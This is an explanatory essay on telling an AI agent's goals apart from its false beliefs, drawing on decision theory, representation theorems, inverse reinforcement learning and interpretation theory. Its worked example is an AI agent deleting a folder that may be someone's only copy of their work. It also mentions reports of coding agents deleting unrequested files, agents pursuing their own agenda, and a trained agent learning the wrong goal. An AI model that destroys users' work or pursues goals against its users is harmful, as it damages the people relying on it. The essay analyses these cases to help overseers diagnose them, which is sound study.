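# Separating what an AI wants from what it wrongly believes when inferring its goals

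## The question and a worked example

Inferring an agent's goals means working out what it wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Its actions depend on both what it wants and what it believes, so a harmful act has more than one possible explanation. The agent may have wanted the harm, not minded it, or wanted something harmless and been wrong about the facts. Philosophers have long asked whether an observer can tell these explanations apart, and economists and statisticians have their own versions of the question.

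The question has become practical now that AI agents act on real files, accounts and machines. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone that aims to deliver a pizza is dangerous if its map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

### Beliefs, desires and the numbers that stand for them

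The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines a belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case. A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by their "direction of fit". A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire is a pressure to change the world. A shopper who finds her fridge empty should stop believing there is milk in it, but she still wants milk, so she goes to the shop.

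Neither a belief nor a desire produces behaviour alone. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often allows a fair guess at the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants things like food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. They point out that a language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs, so its actions have to serve as evidence for both.

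Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Software can have beliefs in this sense, though some readers will object that it has no beliefs or desires at all. On this view, separating goals from mistakes is a problem for a program much as it is for a person, because two different sets of beliefs and desires may predict the same behaviour equally well.

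Decision theory replaces the two attitudes with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all the states S that the world might be in, of the credence in that state times the utility of what A would bring about in it:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S)

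Thoma's *Decision Theory* considers whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Suppose the agent's credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, and the year has a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so an agent who maximises expected utility chooses the boat. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice, so the units are arbitrary and any one outcome can be assigned a utility of zero.

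Computer scientists use two further terms for agents that make long series of choices. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the working assumption is that the agent pursues the largest long-run total. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

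Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or from recorded demonstrations of one, and looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts this with copying the demonstrator's actions directly. Copying is of limited use in situations the demonstrator never encountered, but a recovered reward function can be used to train a new policy for them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals. Engineers have since inferred the penalties that expert drivers seem to take into account and used them to guide self-driving cars in surroundings that the demonstrations did not cover.

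These methods usually assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, except perhaps for random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, including forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. A method that ignores this will record errors as preferences. If we applied such a method to Levine's drone and assumed that the drone's map was right, we would conclude that the drone likes to leave pizzas on highways.

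### The folder

An AI agent is freeing space on a company's disk. It finds a folder that is either a duplicate of another folder or the only copy of somebody's work. Given the evidence available to the agent, there is a 10% chance that the folder is a duplicate. The agent deletes the folder. Keeping it would have been worth 0.

On one reading, the agent was mistaken. Its credence that it was deleting a duplicate was 0.9, far above what the evidence supports, and it valued deleting a duplicate at 1 and deleting the only copy of somebody's work at −5. On the other reading, the agent was careless. Its credence was the accurate 0.1, but it valued deleting a duplicate at 9 and deleting the only copy at −0.56.

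| | Mistaken reading | Careless reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in "duplicate" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence in "only copy" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of deleting a duplicate | 1 | 9 |
| Utility of deleting the only copy | −5 | −0.56 |
| Expected utility of deleting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of keeping | 0 | 0 |

For the mistaken agent, deleting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For the careless agent, it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−0.56), which is also 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. (−0.56 is −5/9 rounded, which affects the result only in the third decimal place.) Both agents delete the folder and prefer deleting to keeping by the same margin, because a credence affects the choice only through its product with a utility.

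The careless agent would rather not destroy the only copy, so it isn't malicious, but it cares about sixteen times as much about clearing out a duplicate. The two readings describe agents with different priorities, not the same values in different units, because multiplying the mistaken agent's values of 1 and −5 by any positive number leaves the loss five times the size of the gain.

### More data and different data

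Whether an observer who has seen one deletion could settle the matter by watching more depends on identification, which statisticians distinguish from estimation. Estimation concerns how close a limited sample brings an observer to the true value of some quantity, while identification concerns whether even unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) reports that, for standard models, statisticians seem to agree that a parameter is identifiable if the mapping from its values to distributions of data is injective, meaning that two different values never produce the same distribution. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) treats this condition as a minimal requirement for a well-defined model.

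Suppose a traveller weighs two suitcases together. A better scale or a hundred repeated weighings would give a more exact total, but not the weight of either case. This is a failure of identification, which the traveller can fix by weighing one case separately.

The same is true of the folder. An observer who watched the agent meet ten thousand folders, with the same evidence and stakes each time, would learn very accurately that it deletes them. But both readings predict this, so separating them requires a different kind of data or an assumption that rules one out in advance.

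Inverse reinforcement learning has a related weakness even when the agent makes no mistakes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both call the problem ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, even more reward functions can fit what it does.

### Why the difference matters

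The two readings call for different repairs. Suppose the company shows the agent the evidence again and the agent takes it in this time, so its credence in "duplicate" is 0.1. If the agent was mistaken, deleting now has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, so it keeps the folder. If it was careless, it has learned nothing new and still deletes the folder.

Information can sometimes stop a careless agent, though. The careless agent's values favor deleting whenever it thinks the chance that the folder is a duplicate is above about 6%, while the mistaken agent's values favor deleting only above about 83%. Proof that the folder is the only copy would therefore stop either agent. But a company can seldom offer proof about every folder, and without near-certainty it would have to change what the careless agent values or remove its permission to delete. An agent that wanted the work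 destroyed would be worse still, because proof that the folder was the only copy would encourage it to delete.

A company that misdiagnoses the cause will fix the wrong thing. If the agent was careless but the company blames a false belief, it will supply better records and keep losing files. If it instead mistakes a false belief for carelessness, it may retrain values that were fine and leave in place whatever fault made the agent misjudge the evidence.

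The two readings also lead to different predictions about what the agent will do elsewhere. Suppose the evidence makes it 50% likely that a second folder is a duplicate, and the agent judges this correctly. With the mistaken agent's values, deleting the folder has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so the agent keeps it. With the careless agent's values, the expected value is about 4.2, so the agent deletes it. This prediction assumes that the mistake was confined to the first folder. An agent that assigns a 0.9 probability to "duplicate" for every folder will delete the second one too, with either set of values.

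Some tests that look promising would not distinguish the two readings. Suppose the agent could give up some utility to learn for certain whether a file is a duplicate before deciding what to do with it. It would then delete duplicates and keep files that have no other copy, for an expected utility of 0.9 on both readings, compared with 0.4 without the check. Either agent would give up as much as 0.5 for the check, so willingness to check is not evidence of good values here.

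Trained systems raise the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report treats this as learning the wrong goal, which was hidden during training because going to that place always meant reaching the coin. An agent that wanted the coin and believed it was still in the old place would also have gone there, though that would be a strange belief when the coin was visible elsewhere.

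People who study AI agents already make a similar distinction between failures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, sets aside "general mistakes", such as clicking Delete instead of Save while correctly understanding that the user wants to keep the file. It does so because general gains in capability will probably remove such mistakes, whereas it considers failure to keep to the user's intent a deeper safety problem. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguishes accidents, which neither the user nor the model intended, from misalignment, in which the model pursues its own agenda.

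Telling the two apart in a given case is harder. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected reports of troubling AI behaviour from social media. They discuss a case almost identical to the folder example. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. They told their automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That is reasonable, but it means their count of incidents depends partly on how they chose to classify cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

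### Four answers

Philosophers and computer scientists have given four answers to the question of whether and how an observer can separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

- Rationality and charity settle it: the observer should assign the beliefs and desires that make the behaviour sensible and that the agent ought to have in its situation, a view with versions in Donald Davidson and David Lewis, whose work Thoma outlines, and in Daniel Dennett, whose position jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, summarises.
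- Nothing in behaviour settles it: any goal at all fits what the agent does unless the observer assumes something about how the agent gets from goals to actions, as Armstrong and Mindermann hold and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts.
- Simplicity settles it: the observer should prefer the explanation with the shortest description, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as the usual way round results like theirs (and reject), and which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts in a narrower form, favouring rewards with a simple structure for agents whose optimality it assumes.
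- A restricted model of error settles it: the observer lists in advance the few ways in which the agent might go wrong and then infers its errors and its preferences together, the approach of Owain Evans and colleagues in two papers of 2015.

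## Why choices alone do not separate belief from desire

The folder example involves a single decision, which provides little evidence. An observer could learn far more from how the agent would choose between any two options, including bets nobody has offered it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, Leonard Savage in 1954 and Richard Jeffrey in 1965 each developed a version of this idea. They started from an agent's preferences, meaning its ranking of the options, and tried to infer its credences and utilities. Their main tool was the representation theorem, a proof that if the preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms, then maximising expected utility with some credences and utilities produces exactly that ranking.

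The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes someone choosing between a lottery that pays a prize if a coin lands heads and one that pays the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers the first lottery, she presumably thinks heads is more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. If the prize would be more useful to her after heads, she might bet on heads even though she thinks tails is more likely.

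### What Savage proved

Savage distinguished states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent cannot control, and outcomes are the things it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state: strolling without an umbrella leads to a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even an act that produces a miserable wet stroll when there is no rain. Informally, his six axioms are:

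- The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act it prefers (the sure-thing principle).
- It ranks outcomes in the same order in every state that it considers possible (state neutrality).
- The size of a prize does not affect which of two events it would rather bet on.
- It is not indifferent between all acts.
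- The states can be divided so finely that changing the outcome in one small enough piece never reverses a strict preference.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all six conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of unit and zero, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Preferences alone therefore seem to reveal what the agent believes.

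The probability function is unique only when paired with a utility function that gives each outcome the same utility in every state. The agent's real utilities may not meet this condition, even with state neutrality. Bradley (2014) points out in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* that state neutrality makes the order of the outcomes the same across states, but not the distances between them. An agent might prefer £100 to £50 in every state and still care ten times as much about the difference in one state as in another. Economists call a utility that varies in this way state-dependent. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni's verdict that state-independence is a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for choice.

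### The product identity

A line of algebra shows how much depends on the convention. Let u(s, a) be the utility of doing act a in state s, and let p and q be two credence functions that give positive probability to the same states. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) changes nothing:

Σ p(s) × u(s, a) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, a)

The left side is the expected utility of act a for an agent with credence p and utility u. The right side is the expected utility of the same act for an agent with credence q and utility v(s, a) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, a). The two sides are equal for every act, so the two agents rank all acts in the same order and by the same margins. Baccelli notes that Savage's axioms cannot exclude the second agent, because they constrain only preferences and the two agents have the same preferences.

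The two readings of the folder come from this identity. The ratio p(s)/q(s) is 9 for "duplicate" and 1/9 for "only copy", and multiplying the mistaken agent's utilities by these ratios gives the careless agent's utilities.

Adding options does not help distinguish the mistaken agent from the careless one. Suppose the agent could also move the folder to slow storage, which the mistaken agent values at 0.6 if the folder is a duplicate and −1 if it is the only copy. This has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44, slightly better than deleting at 0.4. The careless agent's utilities for the same act are 5.4 and −0.11, which also give 0.44. Other combinations of belief and desire fit too. An agent that thinks the two states equally likely, and values deletion at 1.8 if the folder is a duplicate and −1 if it is the only copy, would make all the same choices. Any credence strictly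 between 0 and 1 can produce these choices if the utilities are adjusted to match.

Offering the agent a bet does not separate belief from desire either, because the identity covers prizes as well as files. Suppose the company lets the agent choose between a prize paid if the folder is a duplicate and the same prize paid if it is the only copy. If the prize is worth the same to the agent in both states, an agent with a credence of 0.9 in "duplicate" will bet on that, and an agent with a credence of 0.1 will bet on "only copy". But the careless agent, whose credence is 0.1, will also bet on "duplicate" if it values the prize at 9 when the folder is a duplicate and at 1/9 when it is not. Its expected utilities for the two bets are then 0.9 and 0.1, the same as for a mistaken agent that values the prize at 1 in both states. This reading requires the prize to be worth 81 times as much to the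 agent in one state as in the other, which is hard to believe of a payment that has nothing to do with the folder. However, an observer who rejects the reading is relying on what he already thinks agents value, since no choice by the agent has contradicted it.

In other cases neither reading is far-fetched. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example with currencies in 1990, which Baccelli adapts. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value to her infers that she thinks the two cases equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between two euros in the first case and one euro in the second, since each is worth two dollars. An observer who assumes that euros have a constant value to her infers credences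 of 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Her trades fit both accounts because they determine her credences and utilities only in combination.

Choices do still reveal how the agent ranks two outcomes within one state, because the ratios p(s)/q(s) are all positive and so the rescaling never reverses that ranking. Suppose the agent can run either of two scripts that treat duplicates identically, but only one of them also deletes folders that have no other copy. If the agent strictly prefers the script that spares those folders, it would rather the work survived, whatever its credence. A rich enough set of choices can therefore rule out malice in an agent that maximises expected utility, although it cannot distinguish a mistake from carelessness.

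### Why ordinary updating does not help

New evidence does not separate the readings if both agents agree on how likely the evidence is in each state, even though they start from very different credences.

Let ℓ(s) be the probability of the evidence e in state s, which statisticians call its likelihood. An agent that updates in the standard Bayesian way, by conditionalisation, multiplies its credence in each state by ℓ(s) and then divides by the total, so that the new credences add up to 1. For the agent with credence p, the total is P(e) = Σ p(s) × ℓ(s), and for the agent with credence q it is Q(e) = Σ q(s) × ℓ(s). After updating, the second agent's expected utility for an act a is

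Σ [q(s) × ℓ(s)/Q(e)] × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, a)

= [1/Q(e)] × Σ p(s) × ℓ(s) × u(s, a)

= [P(e)/Q(e)] × Σ [p(s) × ℓ(s)/P(e)] × u(s, a)

The last sum is the first agent's new expected utility for a. The factor in front of it is positive and the same for every act, so the two agents still rank all acts identically. The same argument applies to each further piece of evidence.

For example, suppose the agent finds a log entry that would accompany 20% of duplicates and 80% of sole copies. The mistaken agent's credence in "duplicate" falls from 0.9 to about 0.69, and deleting now has an expected utility of about −0.85. The careless agent's credence falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, and deleting has an expected utility of about −0.30. Both agents now keep the folder. Their thresholds for deleting are far apart, but shared evidence multiplies their odds on "duplicate" by the same factor, and each stops deleting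 once that factor falls below 5/9.

Showing the agent the original evidence again separated the readings earlier because that test broke the condition of shared likelihoods. It moved the mistaken agent's odds from 9 to 1 in favour of "duplicate" to 9 to 1 against, a change by a factor of 81, and left the careless agent's odds unchanged. An observer who relies on this test assumes that the evidence is new information to a mistaken agent but not to a careless one.

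### Describing outcomes more finely

One natural reply is that state-dependence arises only when outcomes are badly described. How much someone enjoys lemonade depends on the weather, but the value of "lemonade in hot weather" does not, because the outcome already includes the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats such descriptions as a requirement of Savage's theory, since state neutrality would otherwise be implausible.

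Robert Aumann raised the underlying objection in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that a consequence is "in the last analysis an experience", which suggests that its value should not depend on what caused it. Bradley is not persuaded, because he generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has just died.

Finer descriptions also clash with the theorem's requirement that the agent rank acts that produce any outcome in any state. One such act would produce "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. In Bradley's life insurance example, a payout is not worth the same to him alive as dead, so the outcome has to be "payout and dead". The theorem then requires him to rank an act that produces this outcome in a state where he is alive. Savage compared such acts to construction lines in geometry, which help with a proof without being part of the figure. But nobody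 can offer such an act to an agent and watch what it does. In the folder case, the company would have to offer an act that destroys the only copy in a state where a second copy exists.

If we leave out the impossible acts, the original ambiguity returns. Deleting a duplicate can happen only when the folder is a duplicate, and deleting the only copy can happen only when it is not. Each outcome then occurs in a single state, so its utility is trivially the same in every state where it occurs, whether deleting the only copy is worth −5 or −0.56. The finer description removes the state-dependence only in name, and the observer still has two possible readings.

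It is also unclear where the refinement would stop. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so the value she places on the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Broome allows that the value of a complete possible world might not depend on her beliefs, but no ordinary choice is between complete worlds.

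### Jeffrey's alternative

Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by giving up the distinction between states, outcomes and acts. In his theory all three are propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how desirable it would be for them to be true. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways A₁, A₂ and so on in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if A is true:

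Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

For example, the desirability of a beach trip is the average of the desirabilities of a sunny trip and a rainy trip, weighted by the probability of each kind of weather given that one goes.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching representation theorem, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, sets out how it relates to the older models. Its uniqueness is weaker than Savage's. Bradley gives the full set of transformations that leave the ranking unchanged. Their effect on beliefs is easiest to see if we measure desirability so that a proposition certain to be true scores 0. We can then replace P and Des with

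P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × Des(A)]

Des′(A) = Des(A) / [1 + c × Des(A)]

for any number c that keeps all the new probabilities positive. Suppose the agent gives A and its negation a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. If c is 1/2, the probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4, and the desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. (This requires every other proposition to have a desirability above −2.) The second agent is more optimistic than the first, gains less from good news and suffers more from bad news, and has exactly the same preferences. An observer cannot even say whether the agent thinks A more likely than not.

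This ambiguity is narrower than the one in the product identity. Two propositions that the agent finds equally desirable always keep the same relative probability, whereas the identity allows any credences on the states that the agent considers possible. But the extra precision comes from preferences that an observer of behaviour never sees. Jeffrey's ranking includes preferences about things nobody can choose, such as whether it rains tomorrow or whether the folder is a duplicate.

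### Adding other kinds of data

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to study agents that can influence which state occurs, a situation that economists call moral hazard. Suppose the agent with the folder can run a free copying tool that doesn't always work. Its credences in "duplicate" and "only copy" are 0.9 and 0.1 without the tool, and 0.98 and 0.02 with it. A rival reading that multiplies the utilities in the two states by w₁ and w₂ must divide the credences by the same numbers, and the results must add up to 1 in both situations:

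0.9/w₁ + 0.1/w₂ = 1

0.98/w₁ + 0.02/w₂ = 1

The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the rival is the original agent. Baccelli proves more generally that no rival remains if the agent can induce as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He assumes that exerting influence either doesn't lower the agent's utility or lowers it by the same amount however the influence is used, and that the utilities do not otherwise vary with the act.

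Baccelli disagrees with Drèze and others, who held that beliefs can be identified from choices only if the agent can influence the states. In some models, an agent judges each act by the least favourable of several probability functions. It therefore uses different probabilities for different acts, and the same algebra can identify them even if the agent has no influence over the states. This is little help with the folder, because Baccelli finds the problem still unsolvable for an agent that has one credence function, maximises expected utility and cannot affect the states.

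In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), Karni and David Schmeidler instead add a second ranking to the agent's ranking of acts. The agent also ranks lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome. These lotteries have stated probabilities, so the ranking depends on how the agent compares outcomes across states and not on its own credences. Once the utilities are known, an observer can infer the agent's credences from its preferences among acts. Experiments in which an AI agent is told the probabilities use the same idea. The drawback is that the lotteries are usually hypothetical, since nobody can arrange for the folder to have been a duplicate with a probability of 0.8.

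Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, show that even when an agent's preferences display state-independence, the probabilities from a method that uses this extra data may differ from those that the standard theorem of Anscombe and Aumann assigns. Passing the usual behavioural tests for state-independence therefore does not guarantee that the usual probabilities are the agent's credences. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni instead uses a richer set of choices. His agents take actions, receive observations and place bets, and their choices reveal which bets have constant utility. These bets provide the reference point that Savage's framework lacks.

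According to Baccelli, Robert Nau went further, arguing that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, which we learn about from what people tell us. Asking an agent is easy, but the inference then depends on whether its reports are accurate rather than on what its choices show.

### When offering a choice changes a belief

All of these methods assume that an observer can discover how an agent would choose among options it does not face. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that even this is doubtful. He disputes the claim that an agent prefers one thing to another exactly when it would choose the first if those were its only options.

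He imagines Karl, who is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other rider go round him than stop. According to the claim, Karl would carry on if changing lanes were impossible. But if Karl doesn't know that it is impossible, he will try to change lanes. If he does find out, he may conclude that the other cyclist cannot change lanes either. He would then stop, although he prefers carrying on to stopping. Karl is perfectly rational and his basic desires are the same throughout, but finding out that he cannot change lanes changes what he believes about the path.

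A company that wants to learn about its agent faces the same difficulty. If it withdraws permission to delete the folder and watches what the agent does instead, the agent may infer that the folder matters. The company could explain that it removed the option at random, but then it has to assume that the agent believes this. Elliott accepts that some refined version of the claim may work, but argues that an observer has to track what the agent learns in each situation. He therefore defends David Lewis's theory of interpretation, in which evidence matters as much as behaviour.

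Elliott also warns that the conditions under which the theorems guarantee unique credences are much stronger than those an agent must meet to count as maximising expected utility. For instance, no rule of rationality requires an agent to have preferences over every conceivable act. Many rational agents will therefore have preferences that fit several sets of credences and utilities, even if we set aside state-dependence.

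### Assumptions that would restore uniqueness

The least demanding remedy in Savage's setting is to find something whose value to the agent does not depend on the state. If the company knew that a certain kind of prize was worth the same to the agent whether or not the folder was a duplicate, it could look for two bets, one on each state, between which the agent was indifferent. For example, if the agent was indifferent between a prize worth 1 if the folder is a duplicate and a prize worth 9 if it is the only copy, its credence that the folder is a duplicate would be 0.9. The company could then infer the agent's values for the two deletions from its other choices. Such a prize probably exists for most agents, but the company would have to learn this from something other than the agent's choices.

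Jeffrey's theory needs different additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two proposals. James Joyce's adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, and Bradley's adds its preferences over conditionals, propositions of the form "if A, then B". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay, also mentions unbounded utility. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, any nonzero c would make some probability negative, so only the original probabilities remain.

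All of these remedies assume that the agent maximises expected utility. In the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott considers agents whose degrees of belief are some transformation of p, such as 9p + 1. Such an agent makes the same choices as an ordinary one if its decision rule compensates, so an observer who is unsure of the rule is also unsure of the beliefs.

An observer can also start by assuming that the agent's credences are the ones its evidence supports. In the folder example, the agent would then have a credence of 0.1 in "duplicate", and the observer would conclude that it is careless. But this assumption rules out the possibility that the agent is mistaken before the observer looks at any choices, so it is justified only to the extent that the observer has reason to think this agent reads its evidence correctly.

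## Rationalization and charity as the answer

If an observer could assume that an agent believes what its evidence supports, the observer could work out the agent's values from its choices. Several philosophers have argued that this assumption, and a similar one about desires, is justified because an agent's beliefs and desires just are, roughly, the ones that make the best sense of the agent. Rationalization requires that the assigned beliefs and desires make the agent's behaviour sensible. Charity requires that they be the ones the agent ought to have, given its evidence.

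### Making sense of a stranger

The principle of charity began as advice about language. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating the speech of a remote people without an interpreter. She can observe little more than which sentences the speakers accept in which circumstances. If her translation has them accepting both a sentence and its negation, she should first suspect that she has mistranslated them. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, compares this with David Hume's argument about miracles, which also favors the less unlikely of two unlikely explanations. In Quine's example, it is more likely that the linguist has mistranslated "not" than that a whole people contradict themselves.

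Donald Davidson gave charity a larger role in the 1970s. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet", and an interpreter who knows no German can tell that he takes the sentence to be true. Kurt's judgment depends on what the sentence means and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, because the interpreter needs each to find the other. Davidson's solution was to hold one steady while studying the other. If Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings, and accepts the sentence when it rains but not when it is dry, it probably means that it is raining.

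The observer of the folder has the same problem, but with desire in place of meaning. The two problems have a shared origin. In a letter that Elliott quotes, David Lewis says that he and Davidson both drew on the project of recovering credences and utilities from choices between gambles.

Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* separates two assumptions in Davidson's principle, that the speaker is largely rational and that his beliefs about his surroundings are largely true. The argument for rationality is that nothing counts as an agent without it. Nobody can believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer without also believing that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and much else. The less coherent a thing's supposed beliefs, desires and movements are, the less reason we have to call it an agent.

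The argument for assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true is weaker. Davidson held that others must be able to decipher a language from public evidence. Ludwig replies that this guarantees only that we could interpret speakers whose beliefs resemble our own, whereas Davidson needs any possible interpreter to be able to understand any possible speaker. On the traditional view, a victim of Descartes's deceiving demon could reason perfectly and be wrong about almost everything around him.

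Davidson also claimed that an error makes sense only against a background of true belief. Siantonas gives the example of someone who wrongly says that there is milk in the fridge. We can take her to be wrong about milk and a fridge only because we assume that she is right about other things, such as that the house has a fridge and that fridges are cold. Without those beliefs, it would be unclear what her mistake was about. Davidson even doubted that anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat, but Siantonas objects that Aristotle argued against people who did.

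The milder version of the claim helps with the folder example. An agent can wrongly believe that a folder is a duplicate only if it understands what folders and copies are and what deleting does. An observer who explains the deletion by this false belief must therefore also credit the agent with that understanding, which he can check against the rest of its behaviour.

Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that truth is the wrong thing to maximise. In his example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is also drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden, whom he has never seen. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter should instead assign Paul the beliefs and desires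 that the interpreter would have in Paul's place. Paul then has a false belief about the man in front of him, which is plainly the right result.

Grandy's reason was that we interpret people largely to predict what they will do, and we make those predictions by using ourselves as a model. Siantonas illustrates this with an interpretation on which a man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. Even if this interpretation were correct, nobody could use it to predict what the man would do next.

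Prediction is also central to Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes a strategy called the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs. If the strategy yields many reliable predictions of something's behaviour, Dennett counts that thing as a believer in the full sense.

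Dennett's fundamental rule is that an observer should assign an agent the beliefs it ought to have. He derives a more specific rule from this, that the observer should assign all the truths that the agent's experience has made available and that matter to its interests. An observer who assigns a false belief must explain how the agent came by it. Dennett calls this explanation a "special genealogy", and it consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar who hallucinates a snake may believe that there is one on the next stool. He reaches this belief sensibly from his true beliefs that he seems to see a snake and that the stool is less than a yard away. The observer must also give a special explanation for strange or self-destructive desires.

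We are also slow to accept ignorance as an excuse. Dennett gives the example of someone who says he didn't know the gun was loaded, although he was awake and watching when it was loaded. If an agent had just opened a file marked "only copy", an observer would likewise want to know how it could have missed the warning before accepting that it was mistaken.

### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what light and sound have reached him throughout his life. The observer has to work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis wants to know how, and how far, the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about his mind, rather than to offer a practical method. He proposes six principles. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two are Rationalization and Charity.

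Rationalization applies the decision theory of the previous sections. At a given moment, Karl must do exactly one of the things on a list of possible actions. The observer must assign him beliefs and desires that give the action he takes the highest expected utility on that list, or tie it for the highest. If Karl's arm goes up, he must have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea.

A crude form of Charity would give Karl the observer's own beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers a version that allows for the different life Karl has led. It requires an inductive method M, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that works for both Karl and us:

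M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

It also requires a set of basic values V, meaning things wanted for their own sake, from which both sets of desires follow:

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires

V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

For example, a sailor who has never heard that lemons prevent scurvy may not want lemons, while one who knows this wants a crate of them. Both want to stay healthy, and their desires for lemons differ only because their beliefs do. The relations hold only approximately because training can also affect the method and the values. Karl's training, for instance, may have taught him to avoid hasty generalisations, which would change his method, or to like raw eel, which would change his values.

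On this version, Charity sometimes requires the observer to assign a false belief. If Karl's evidence would have misled us, we should assume it misled him. Crediting him with a true belief he had no reason to hold would be as bad an interpretation as attributing a baseless false belief to him.

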